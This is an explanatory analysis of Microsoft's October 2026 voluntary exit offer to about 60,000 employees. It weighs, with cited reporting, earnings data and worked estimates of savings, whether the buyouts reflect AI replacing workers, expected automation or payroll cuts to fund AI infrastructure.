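# Microsoft's October 2026 buyout offer: were workers replaced by AI, or was payroll cut to pay for AI infrastructure?

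## What Microsoft offered, and to whom

Microsoft had about 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026. On 26 October it offered about 60,000 of them severance pay if they chose to leave, under what it calls the Voluntary Exit Offer. The offer followed almost a year and a half of layoffs and an earlier buyout for long-serving staff, and it came while Microsoft was spending record sums on AI data centres. Some reporters treated it as AI pushing people out of office jobs. Others saw a company trimming its wage bill to pay for computers. A Microsoft spokesperson said AI was not driving the buyouts, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026).

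### How a buyout differs from a layoff

In a buyout, the employer decides how much to offer and who is eligible, and each eligible employee chooses whether to leave. This gives the employer less control than a layoff, in which it picks the jobs to end and the people in them have to go. An employer offering a buyout can't know in advance how many people will leave, or which ones, and those who could most easily find another job have the most reason to take the money.

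A company that offers a buyout gets something in return. Moran, an employment lawyer, told Fortune (2026) in April, after Microsoft's first buyout, that layoffs are more complicated because the company has to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to avoid the risk of lawsuits. A buyout also spares loyal staff the blow of dismissal. But Moran said the employer still makes the offer, in her paraphrase of its message, "because we need to cut some staff". Calling a buyout voluntary means only that employees decide whether to take it, and the employer may still want a smaller workforce.

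Fear of a later layoff also limits how freely some employees can choose. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call*, a campaign page for a support meeting on 7 December, presents the decision as a choice between leaving on your own terms and staying at the risk of being laid off later. What We Will organises workers, so it has an interest in presenting the decision that way. Still, Microsoft had given staff reason to worry, because its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told them in July to expect more changes.

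### The terms

Coleman announced the offer in a memo, which Microsoft also posted on its blog as "Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer". Employees in Canada, India, the UK and the US were eligible if they were at level 70 or below and worked in a participating part of the company, as Millward reported in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (2026). Level 70 is high on Microsoft's internal scale. It includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, according to *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by the technology news site GeekWire.

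Employees need no minimum age or length of service to qualify, Bishop (2026) reported for GeekWire in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer*. Performance does not affect eligibility either. Eligibility depends on the team, because the head of each organisation within Microsoft decided whether its staff could have the offer, and some, including the head of sales, excluded theirs. Microsoft has not published a full list of the teams. It told eligible employees by individual email, according to Devadasan's *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*.

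The package matches Microsoft's standard severance for laid-off workers. In the US it includes at least eight weeks' pay, health care, career services and continued stock vesting, a spokesperson told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*. Technology companies pay part of their wages in shares that employees receive in instalments over several years, and continued vesting means that some of those instalments still arrive after they leave. Terms elsewhere vary with local labour law, and Microsoft has not published any for the UK, where it employs about 6,000 people.

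*Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026) summarises the detailed terms as described by Avier Advisors, a US financial planning firm. US cash severance is two weeks of base pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 39. Someone with five years at the company would get 20 weeks, and someone with just under ten years would reach the maximum. Stock keeps vesting for 12 months, and career coaching lasts four months. Anyone who accepts can't work for Microsoft again for two years.

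Coleman called the scheme a "time-limited, voluntary program" but gave no closing date. According to Avier, workers have until 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 9 December 2026 to sign. They can change their minds within seven days of signing, and those who stay in the program will leave Microsoft on 31 December. Avier did not say whether these dates apply in all four countries.

### Eligible is not the same as leaving

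Microsoft's offer is open to 60,000 people, or 27% of its workforce. Headline writers rounded that share to "a quarter" or "nearly 30%", and a hurried reader could mistake either figure for the size of the cut.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company expects under 5% of eligible employees to accept, and that 3% to 5% accept similar offers at other companies. "We don't expect 60,000 people to walk out the door," the spokesperson said, in a remark Ingham quotes. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told staff she expected very few to accept because of the growth opportunities inside the company.

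Five per cent of 60,000 is 3,000 people, or about 1.3% of all Microsoft employees. If the forecast holds, the buyout will remove fewer people than the July 2026 layoffs did, even though Microsoft offered it to more than a quarter of the company.

The journalist Millward estimated a much larger figure, 18,000 departures, by assuming that the exit offer would have the same take-up rate as the spring buyout, about 30%. Microsoft never forecast that figure, and the spring rate looks like a poor guide because that scheme offered more generous terms to people much closer to retirement. But the forecast of under 5% is Microsoft's own, and the company has good reason to predict few departures because a low number could help it reassure staff and keep its best engineers.

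The actual figure is unknown as of 6 December. Devadasan, writing on 4 December, had only the forecast. Staff can sign until 9 December and, according to Avier's timetable, withdraw for a week after that, so any count before mid-December would be provisional.

### The cuts that came before

The exit offer is the fifth large reduction, or attempted reduction, since the spring of 2025.

In May 2025 Microsoft laid off about 6,000 people, 3% of its workforce, including 1,985 in its home state of Washington. A spokesperson told Nickelsburg (2025) that the cuts were "necessary to best position the company for success in a dynamic marketplace", which gives no specific reason for them. Microsoft laid off about 9,000 more in July, its largest round since 2023. HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* puts the total for the year at more than 15,000, with over 40% of the cuts in software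 engineering.

On 23 April 2026 Microsoft announced the Voluntary Retirement Program (the retirement program), which would pay employees to leave. It was the first scheme of its kind in the company's 51-year history. US employees were eligible if their age plus years of service came to at least 70, so a 52-year-old who had joined at 34 would just qualify. The number eligible is usually given as 8,750, which is an estimate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) took the 7% from an unnamed person familiar with the plan and applied it to the 125,000 US employees Microsoft had in June 2025. HCAMag's headline wrongly gave the share as 7% of the whole workforce, when it was nearer 4%.

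The two buyouts offer similar cash but different health cover. An internal summary that GeekWire saw in the spring set the retirement program's lump sums at eight to 39 weeks of base pay, and Avier gives the same range for the exit offer. People who took retirement could keep Microsoft's medical, dental and vision insurance for themselves and their dependents for up to five years. The exit offer has no such extension, as Kanchwala notes in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*. The difference is large for an American of 60, because the public Medicare scheme generally starts at 65 and private insurance before then is expensive. OPB reported that Microsoft had made the earlier terms more generous to encourage people to accept, and that this is partly why the company expects lower uptake now.

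More than 30% of those eligible took the retirement program, at least 2,600 people by Bloomberg's estimate. Microsoft now expects about the same number of departures from the new offer, though nearly seven times as many employees are eligible. The company had planned for a $900 million charge for the retirement program, according to GeekWire, but Microsoft later reported that it had cost less than expected. Buyouts save nothing at first, because the employer pays severance immediately and recovers it over the following months and years in wages it no longer owes.

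The next round, on 6 July 2026, was compulsory. Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 roles, 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in Xbox and in its commercial business. Coleman wrote in her memo to staff that day, *The latest in our company transformation*, that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year. She cited the retirement program as a way to reduce the need for layoffs and promised to "continue exploring similar approaches in the future". Microsoft made the exit offer sixteen weeks later.

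Microsoft's headcount has fallen by less than these figures. The company employed about 228,000 people at the end of June 2025 and 223,000 a year later. It laid off some 9,000 in a single month between those dates, so it must have been adding people elsewhere. Microsoft has said that its headcount will fall again in fiscal 2027, the accounting year that began on 1 July 2026, and any departures under the exit offer will count towards that fall.

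### What "because of AI" can mean

Moran cited AI and financial pressure together when she explained why buyouts were becoming popular. Much of the writing about Microsoft also combines the two, which is easy to do because people use the phrase "because of AI" for at least four different claims.

The simplest meaning of "replaced by AI" is that AI already does the work. Suppose ten people in a human resources department used to answer questions about pay and leave, software now answers most of them, and the company keeps four of the ten people. Someone who makes this claim should be able to name the software and show that the questions still get answered.

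Managers may instead cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon. In that case, no tool has yet replaced the people who left, and if the managers are wrong, the company has to hire again or neglect the work.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI that can't do their work. Data centres and chips are expensive, and a company that wants to protect its profits while buying them may try to save on payroll. A game designer could be laid off for this reason even if no program could design the game.

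AI may also change what customers want to buy, so that some products need fewer people and others need more. In July Coleman linked part of the commercial cuts to Microsoft's new Frontier Company, which places engineers with customers to help them adopt AI. In this case the company cuts some jobs and adds others, but the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones.

These explanations lead to different expectations about jobs at Microsoft. Jobs that software has taken over probably won't return, but those cut to pay for construction might if the construction slows or starts to pay for itself. If Microsoft is mostly shifting people around, its total headcount should hold fairly steady while the make-up of its workforce changes.

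These distinctions also help in interpreting Microsoft's denials. Coleman wrote in July that the roles the company was eliminating "are not being replaced by AI". Taken literally, this denies that AI already does those people's work, and perhaps that it soon will. A company could truthfully say this while cutting payroll to pay for data centres. In the same paragraph, she conceded that some everyday tasks "can now be automated". The spokesperson's statement in October that AI is not driving the buyouts goes further but is vaguer, since "driving" could cover any of the four claims or only the first. Coleman didn't mention AI in her October memo.

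The exit offer can be read in three ways. The displacement reading is that Microsoft needs fewer people because AI does their work or soon will. *Microsoft offers 60,000 workers voluntary redundancy buyout option* (Collins, 2026) points towards this reading by mentioning an "AI revolution" in its headline. The funding reading is that Microsoft is cutting its payroll to offset the cost of AI infrastructure, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *60,000 Microsoft employees offered voluntary buyouts as AI buildout costs bite* suggests. The restructuring reading, which is closest to Microsoft's own account, is that the company is moving staff between businesses as its priorities change, without a large net cut.

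## The case that AI is taking over the workers' jobs

Journalists who link the exit offer to AI seldom explain the link. CBS News' *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI* (2026) joins the two with "as", which means only that both are happening at once. Kanchwala does the same with "As AI Reshapes Work" in *'Plenty Opportunities Going Forward'*. Collins goes further in the TechRadar headline, where an "AI revolution" could be the reason a quarter of the workforce "can now leave", but an offer to leave is not evidence that software can do the work.

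The Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported in *Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026) that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tied the offer to the company's AI transformation. In its social media blurb, the station described AI as "driving" the buyouts, a word Microsoft's spokesperson had rejected. Nadella's quoted remarks are milder. He talked about getting existing staff into a "new configuration" and said that software engineering would "thrive". Those remarks support the view that AI is changing jobs at Microsoft, which is a weaker claim than that it has taken them.

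The most direct claim that AI is replacing workers concerns the spring retirement program. Moneywise's *Microsoft is planning voluntary retirement buyouts for some senior employees* (2026) has a subheading that reads "Layoffs target the workers AI is replacing". The article supports this with a theory that middle managers' jobs are the easiest to automate and with cuts at other companies, but it gives no example of AI doing a Microsoft manager's work. Microsoft also based eligibility on age and length of service, which have little to do with whether software can do someone's job.

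EconoTimes' *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer as Former Manager Urges Leaner AI Teams* (2026) reports that Merill Fernando, a former Microsoft product manager, called for a smaller workforce that makes more use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He recommends this change but doesn't say that Microsoft has already made it. He thinks rivalry between teams has slowed the company down. He also said that layoffs had harmed former colleagues and their families.

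Some reporters explained the offer without referring to AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* treats the offer as a possible prelude to layoffs, because layoffs had followed the retirement program.

### What executives have said about AI doing the work

Microsoft's executives have made a better case for displacement than the press has. In April 2025 Nadella said that software had written "maybe 20 to 30 percent of the code" in "some of our projects". The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code* kept those qualifications and added that it wasn't clear how Microsoft measured the share or how much code was involved. Other outlets dropped them, as in The Express Tribune's headline, *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code*. That article also cites a forecast by Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, that AI could be writing 95% of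 code by 2030.

Nadella's figure was eighteen months old when Microsoft made the exit offer, and the true share has probably risen a lot since. In September 2026, a Microsoft engineer with the very senior technical rank of distinguished engineer said that the era of typing code was "absolutely over", according to *Microsoft Engineer Declares Era Of Typing Code Is 'Absolutely Over'* (Leong, 2026).

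Even if AI writes a very high share of the code, it doesn't replace the same share of jobs, because engineers do more than write code. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week writing code. If AI takes over 30% of that writing, it frees a tenth of the week. At Scott's 95%, it would free just under a third. The engineer then spends some of that time checking what the AI wrote. Nadella discussed this in a podcast interview with Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer, released on 16 November. According to the Chinese-language account by AGI 2050 (2026), *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈*, he argued that verification becomes the most expensive part of software engineering once code is cheap, and warned that agents are getting more capable but less reliable. Microsoft could use the remaining time to employ fewer engineers or to build more software.

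At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella held up the developers of Cowork, an AI agent in the Microsoft 365 office applications, as a model for the company. The eleven developers direct agents that do most of the work, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* (Arshad, 2026). "They build a software factory that builds the product," Nadella said.

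This is the most direct evidence for the view that AI is replacing workers, because the head of the company describes agents doing engineers' work and says he wants more teams like this one. But Cowork is a new product, so no larger team shrank to eleven developers when the agents arrived. To tell whether agents reduced the number of developers needed, one would need to know how many a similar product took three years ago. The count also leaves out the people who maintain the applications Cowork runs in.

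Small teams may affect new recruits before existing staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, reported that Nadella also talked to Orosz about a slowdown in junior hiring. According to AGI 2050's summary, the slowdown is transitional and Microsoft is adding jobs in systems, infrastructure and AI models. If agents now do the tasks that Microsoft once gave to beginners, AI could be reducing jobs there without layoffs or buyouts. The people displaced would be graduates whom Microsoft never hired, so counts of departures would not include them.

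The most specific claim outside engineering concerns customer support. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then chief commercial officer, told staff that AI had saved more than $500 million the year before in call centres alone, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025). Althoff also said AI was raising productivity in sales. Assuming, for illustration, that a support worker costs $50,000 a year, $500 million would pay for 10,000 of them for a year.

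The call-centre savings may reflect large-scale displacement, but Althoff's reported remark leaves open whether they came from wages, shorter calls or smaller payments to outside firms. Companies often use contractors to run call centres, and when AI takes over a contractor's work, the client's own headcount stays the same. The savings also came well before the exit offer, so they can't show why Microsoft made it.

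Althoff spoke just after the July 2025 layoffs. That week Brad Smith, the company's president, said that AI productivity was "not a predominant factor" in the year's job cuts. Futurism's *Automation Asphyxiation* calls this a stretch and notes that Smith was speaking at an event to announce a large donation for AI education. Smith's wording does not rule out AI as a lesser factor.

AI also has to be cheap enough to replace people. In May, Angelo (2026) argued in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* that using AI cost more than paying human employees. He cited a report that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI. This is weak evidence about cost, because Microsoft owns GitHub and has an interest in its engineers using its own product. Microsoft was also still using AI for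 coding, since the engineers were switching from one coding agent to another.

### Revenue per employee

If AI is doing more of the work, Microsoft should be able to sell more with the same number of people. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.1 million in fiscal 2025 to $1.5 million in fiscal 2026, according to a report by the investment bank KeyBanc that Millward cites.

The 36% rise in revenue per employee, from $1.1 million to $1.5 million, is too large for one year and seems to span two. Microsoft reported revenue of $281.7 billion for fiscal 2025 and had 228,000 employees at the end of that year, or $1.24 million in revenue per employee. The $1.1 million figure fits fiscal 2024. Multiplying KeyBanc's $1.5 million by the latest headcount implies revenue of about $335 billion for fiscal 2026. On that basis, revenue per employee rose by about 21% in the latest year.

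| Fiscal year | Revenue | Employees at year end | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $125.8 billion | 144,000 | $0.87 million |
| 2024 | $245.1 billion | 228,000 | $1.08 million |
| 2025 | $281.7 billion | 228,000 | $1.24 million |
| 2026 | about $335 billion (implied by KeyBanc's ratio) | 223,000 | $1.50 million |

Those who think AI is replacing workers can point to how Microsoft's hiring changed after 2024. The company added 84,000 employees in the five years up to 2024. In the two years since, its revenue has grown by more than a third while its headcount has fallen slightly. AI tools spread through its offices over the same period, which could explain how it grew without adding staff overall.

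However, the smaller headcount accounts for only about an eighth of the latest rise in revenue per employee. The rest came from selling more. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000 employees, revenue per employee would still have reached about $1.47 million.

Microsoft's revenue per employee can rise without AI doing anyone's job. Its cloud business rents out computing power, and a data centre with twice as many servers can earn twice the rent without twice as many accountants or lawyers. Similarly, if Microsoft raises the price of a subscription by 10% and its customers stay, revenue per employee in that business rises by 10% without any change in how people work.

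Microsoft also has much more equipment per employee. It spent $115.9 billion on equipment in the last fiscal year, by Arshad's account, which comes to about $520,000 for each employee. An airline that buys bigger planes carries more passengers per pilot without replacing any pilots. Some economists see the exit offer as part of a shift among big technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*). That shift could happen because machines do what the workers did, or because the machines earn money in a business that never needed many workers, and revenue per employee would rise either way.

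Microsoft's revenue per employee had already risen by about 23% between 2019 and 2024, when the company was hiring fast and for most of that time had no AI that could write much of its software.

### Cutting staff before AI can do the work

Managers who expect AI to take over a job in two years might start reducing staff now, through buyouts and unfilled posts, to avoid a large layoff later. They might also think that a short-handed team will learn to use agents faster. Expected automation could therefore explain the buyout offer even if, as Microsoft said in July, AI wasn't replacing the eliminated roles.

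Microsoft has not said that the exit offer was meant to replace workers with AI, though some of Nadella's remarks in November come close. Constantin reports that Orosz asked Nadella directly whether the offer was a prelude to layoffs, and that Nadella didn't answer. In Arshad's account, the question was about layoffs driven by AI. Nadella replied that he wished he could say "it'll all be the same", but "I cannot", and that Microsoft's people "will have to be configured in different ways". These remarks, his praise for an eleven-developer team and the slowdown in junior hiring suggest that Microsoft is preparing to need fewer engineers for each product.

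Microsoft could use fewer engineers per product without employing fewer engineers overall, though, if it makes more products. In the same interview, Nadella spoke of the company's 200,000 people flourishing and "growing even". Executives have reasons to sound hopeful about jobs, so his remarks aren't conclusive, but they are some evidence against the idea that he has a much smaller company in mind.

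The buyout would also be a poor way to prepare for such a change, since the engineers who are best at directing agents may be among the first to take the money. And if managers planned to run most of the company on teams like Cowork's, they would need far more departures than the few Microsoft expects. Someone who thinks Microsoft is cutting jobs in anticipation of AI could answer that this is only the first step. That is hard to refute until we see what Microsoft does next, and the same could be said of almost any staff cut at a company that uses AI.

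Nadella suggested another connection between AI and the departures. He told Orosz that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about transforming, and that people who felt stuck in their team could "vote with" their feet. Arshad takes this to mean that staff who don't want to change how they work can accept the package and leave. AI would then affect who leaves, but not necessarily how many jobs there are. For example, an engineer who dislikes working through agents might take the money because the job has changed, and Microsoft might fill the same job with someone who enjoys working that way.

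### What records could confirm it

Most of the evidence would come from what happens to a job after someone leaves it. If AI has already taken over the work, the job should stay unfilled and the work should still get done. Microsoft's records would show AI agents closing support tickets, or writing and testing code changes, that people on that team used to handle. The records would also need to show that colleagues and contractors hadn't taken on the work.

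If Microsoft offered the buyouts because it expected AI to take over the work later, the evidence would be different. Budgets drawn up before the offer would set lower staff numbers for 2027 or 2028 and justify them by what managers expected agents to be able to do by then. In the meantime, posts would stay empty while work piled up or the remaining staff worked longer hours.

None of this appears to be public. Outsiders have only an April 2025 figure for AI's share of code, a savings figure from an unnamed source and the size of one team. In its published account of introducing AI tools to its own engineers, Microsoft says the early aim was familiarity and that "the goal wasn't immediate productivity gains". The account doesn't link the tools to any jobs the company no longer fills.

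The records for the exit offer can't exist yet, because employees who accept it will leave on 31 December. Job advertisements may give outsiders their first clue. If Microsoft advertises in early 2027 for the same kinds of work in the same teams, it will be hard to argue that AI took those jobs. If it doesn't, AI will be one possible explanation, along with a tighter budget and a change of priorities.

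## The case that payroll is being cut to pay for data centres

Microsoft's yearly spending on chips and data centres has grown about sevenfold in five years. Payroll is one of the few large costs that managers can reduce within months.

Reporters were linking Microsoft's shrinking workforce to its AI spending before the October buyout offer. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the shrinking workforce alongside the company's spending forecast and described the reduction as a step to reduce costs "in other areas". After the offer, *Microsoft's AI workforce reset targets 27% of global staff in new buyout* (Randall, 2026) described a restructuring "under the pressure of artificial intelligence investment", and Tom's Hardware put the cost of building data centres in its headline. The investment bank KeyBanc thinks Microsoft is protecting its profit margins. This is a more careful claim, because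 a company with plenty of cash can still worry about its margins.

Economists give limited support to the view that Microsoft is cutting payroll to pay for data centres. John mentions some who see a shift from workers to equipment, but according to his article's summary, outside economists largely agree with Microsoft that the offer isn't about cutting headcount. One of them, Joseph Phillips of Seattle University, told John he didn't see a plan for major downsizing.

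### How much Microsoft is spending

Press figures for Microsoft's spending differ mainly in which twelve months they cover and whether they include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to its capital expenditure when the lease starts, although it pays the rent over many years.

| Period | Measure | Amount | Finance leases |
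|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | Cash paid for property and equipment | $115.9 billion | Excluded |
| Fiscal 2026 | Capital expenditure | about $145 billion | Included |
| September 2026 quarter | Cash paid for property and equipment | $39.4 billion | Excluded |
| September 2026 quarter | Capital expenditure | $45.2 billion | Included |
| December 2026 quarter | Capital expenditure (forecast) | over $50 billion | Included |
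| Calendar 2026 | Capital expenditure (forecast) | about $170 billion | Included |

The $115.9 billion is the sum of $80.1 billion for the nine months to March, from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, and $35.8 billion for the June quarter. That is 79% more than the $64.6 billion in cash that Microsoft spent in fiscal 2025.

The $145 billion covers the same fiscal year but includes finance leases. Capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the first quarter, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), which follows the company. It was $31.9 billion in the third quarter and $41 billion in the fourth, which leaves about $37 billion of the total for the second quarter.

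Some of the confusion comes from a $175 billion spending forecast that covers calendar 2026 rather than Microsoft's fiscal year. On the April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) forecast roughly $190 billion for the calendar year, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts had expected $154.6 billion.

In July Microsoft (2026) lowered the forecast to about $175 billion because of an accounting change that raised the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. Whether a lease counts as a finance lease depends partly on how much of the building's life it covers. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the company's investment plans were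 otherwise unchanged.

She lowered the forecast again on 28 October, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported the same figure. The forecast also fits Microsoft's quarterly spending. The company spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $52 billion for the last three.

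The forecast fell from $190 billion to $170 billion. Reclassified leases account for $15 billion of the fall, and late deliveries that Microsoft now expects in the first half of 2027 account for the other $5 billion, so the lower forecast doesn't show that Microsoft was economising.

### How the spending reaches profit

Suppose Microsoft buys $6 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years. It pays the supplier at about the time the servers arrive, so its cash falls by $6 billion then. Depreciation spreads the cost over the six years, so the purchase reduces profit by only $1 billion each year.

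Pay affects profit much sooner. An employee who costs $300,000 a year lowers that year's profit by about $300,000. If the employee leaves and Microsoft doesn't fill the job, the company takes a severance charge and then saves the full $300,000 every year. A finance chief who expects depreciation to climb for several years could therefore offset it with payroll cuts.

Much of that depreciation is still to come. Microsoft has spent between two thirds and three quarters of its capital expenditure this year on short-lived assets, mostly processors. If those last six years and everything else lasts 25, the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to spend in 2026 will add about $22 billion a year to its costs. The net increase will be smaller, since some older equipment will become fully depreciated in the meantime.

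The increase in depreciation so far is easier to measure. opencapital.sh's *Depreciation Amortization And Other*, a page of figures compiled from company accounts, shows a rise from $7.7 billion in the March 2025 quarter to $10.2 billion a year later. That $2.5 billion increase is equivalent to about $10 billion a year. This is only a rough guide to the extra depreciation, because the figures include other items and fluctuate from quarter to quarter.

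### Is Microsoft short of cash?

In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in cash and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Its net income was $36.6 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release. Free cash flow was about half of that, mainly because Microsoft subtracts the full price of equipment from cash when it pays, but subtracts it from profit over several years, as depreciation.

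In fiscal 2026, Microsoft had about $67 billion in free cash flow and returned over $43 billion of it to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It spent about $3.4 billion on buybacks from April to June alone. If Microsoft had badly needed money for data centres, it could have stopped the buybacks before asking any employees to leave.

Microsoft could also have bought fewer chips. An analyst asked Hood in July how Microsoft would cope if the industry built too much, and she replied that the company could slow its purchases of processors, which have fairly short lead times. She also called spending on land and buildings "quite flexible". Microsoft has chosen not to slow down, because customers want more computing power than it can supply. They have signed contracts worth $677 billion for services Microsoft has yet to deliver.

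But cash is getting tighter, although Microsoft isn't close to running out. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion in June 2025 to $78.3 billion in March 2026. Hood expects capital expenditure to accelerate in the first half of 2027, and two days after the exit offer she told investors that Microsoft would look for additional funding when it was attractive. She said it had used leases for this but had not yet turned to the debt markets. She expects free cash flow to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027, whereas Herrera noted that Meta's had just turned negative.

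### Are its margins under pressure?

Microsoft's margins give more support to the view that payroll is being cut to pay for data centres. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells, which at Microsoft include running its data centres. Operating margin is the share left after operating expenses too. The figures below come from the October results and from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*.

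| September quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $65.6 billion | $77.7 billion | $92.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 69.4% | 69.0% | about 68% |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | 22.8% | 20.2% | about 18% |
| Operating margin | 46.6% | 48.9% | 49.7% |

Microsoft's gross margin has slipped as it sells more cloud computing, which costs more to provide than software. Its operating margin has still risen, because operating expenses have grown much more slowly than revenue. In the latest quarter, they rose 6%, to about $16.6 billion, while revenue rose 19%. If expenses had also risen 19%, they would have been about $2 billion higher and the operating margin would have been about 47.5%.

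Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft is making room for machines*, rejects the idea that Microsoft needs to cut staff to pay for data centres, partly because the company's margins are the highest in its history. Those margins are evidence against financial trouble. They are weaker evidence against the idea that Microsoft is protecting its margins, since restraint on payroll may be one reason they are so high. Hood has told investors to expect operating margin to fall by less than a percentage point in fiscal 2027, which gives managers some reason to look for savings, though hardly an urgent one.

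AI and payroll may compete most directly within Microsoft's operating expenses, which include the large amounts of computing power its researchers use to develop AI models and products. Hood expects operating expenses, including that research computing, to grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage in fiscal 2027. If that part of the computing bill grows faster, other operating costs will have to grow more slowly for her forecast to hold, and pay is probably the largest of them.

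In April Hood told investors that headcount would fall in the coming fiscal year, and in the next sentence that operating expenses would rise because of AI investment in "compute, data, and talent". This is the best evidence available outside the company that payroll is being cut to pay for AI infrastructure. But Hood gave "pace and agility" as the reason for the lower headcount, and didn't say that Microsoft was cutting staff to pay for computing.

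In October, an analyst asked Microsoft's finance chief how the company could keep an operating margin near 50%. She cited revenue growth first, then said the company directs its operating expenses towards "building the new thing" or towards security and quality. Her answer is consistent with the view that payroll is being cut to pay for data centres, but it is weak evidence for it, because finance chiefs at most large companies would like to spend less on old products and more on new ones.

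The timing of the two buyouts has a similar weakness as evidence. Microsoft announced the retirement program six days before its April results and the exit offer two days before its October results, so investors heard about lower staffing and higher spending in the same week. That might have helped Microsoft if it wanted to look disciplined. But large companies often make staffing decisions around the time they set budgets and forecasts, whatever their reasons.

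### What the departures would save

The table is based on two assumptions: each employee costs Microsoft $300,000 a year in salary, bonus, shares and benefits, and the company fills none of the vacated jobs. It compares 5% uptake, the upper limit of the company's forecast, with the 30% uptake of the spring retirement program.

| | 5% uptake | 30% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving | 3,000 | 18,000 |
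| Yearly saving | $0.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Saving as a share of 2026 capital expenditure ($170 billion) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Saving as a share of the yearly rise in depreciation (about $10 billion) | about 9% | about 55% |
| Gain in operating margin, on fiscal 2026 revenue of $331 billion | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

At 5% uptake, the offer can't pay for much of a data centre programme. At the rate Microsoft expects to spend this quarter, $0.9 billion would cover less than two days of its spending. The late deliveries alone changed the year's spending forecast by more than five times that amount, and in April Microsoft estimated that higher component prices would cost it nearly 28 times that amount.

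The same saving is larger relative to profit. An extra 0.3 points of operating margin would offset a noticeable part of the margin fall, which Hood expects to be less than one point. If 18,000 people left, the saving would more than offset the fall. So the offer could help Microsoft meet a margin target even though it does almost nothing to finance construction. But Microsoft has forecast only a small number of leavers, and it would have had to plan for far more if it were counting on the larger saving.

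Even these estimates of the savings are probably too high. Microsoft's income statement has no separate line for payroll, but its operating expenses give a rough check on the $300,000. At the September quarter's rate, they come to about $66 billion a year, or just under $300,000 for each of its 223,000 employees. They include computing, advertising and other non-staff costs, but leave out some employees whose pay counts as a direct cost of what Microsoft sells. For example, Microsoft put about $350 million of its planned $900 million in retirement-program costs outside operating expenses. Overall, $300,000 looks high as an average for the whole company, though it could be right for experienced engineers in the US.

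Pay is also much lower in India, one of the four countries where Microsoft made the offer. If half of 3,000 leavers worked there and cost $60,000 each, the yearly saving would fall from $0.9 billion to $0.54 billion.

Microsoft would also have to pay people to leave. An employee with five years' service, whose $300,000 annual pay includes $180,000 in base pay and $60,000 in shares, would get 20 weeks of severance, or about $69,000, and another 12 months of vesting, worth about $60,000. For 3,000 such employees, the total would be about $0.39 billion, excluding health cover and career coaching. They would leave on 31 December, halfway through fiscal 2027, so Microsoft would save only $0.45 billion in pay that year. It would barely break even in fiscal 2027 and would not see a full year's saving until fiscal 2028.

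The spring buyout suggests a similar delay. At least 2,600 people left, and Microsoft (2026) reported that the program cost less than expected. The average cost was therefore below about $350,000 per person, and at the assumed rate of pay, the savings would take up to 14 months to cover it.

### Small savings, repeated

Someone who thinks payroll is being cut to pay for data centres could reply that the buyout offer is only one of several cuts. If 3,000 people leave in December, the five rounds since May 2025 would have removed about 25,000 people. At $300,000 each, that would save $7.6 billion a year, about three quarters of the rise in depreciation.

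But because Microsoft was also hiring, its headcount fell by only about 5,000 in fiscal 2026, which saves $1.5 billion a year at the same rate of pay. The reply is stronger if it includes the people Microsoft would otherwise have added. If its workforce had grown by 5% that year, which would be modest for a company whose revenue grew by 18%, it would have ended the year with about 16,000 more employees than it did, at a cost of about $4.9 billion a year. Most of that saving would come from people Microsoft never hired, and only a minor part from the buyouts.

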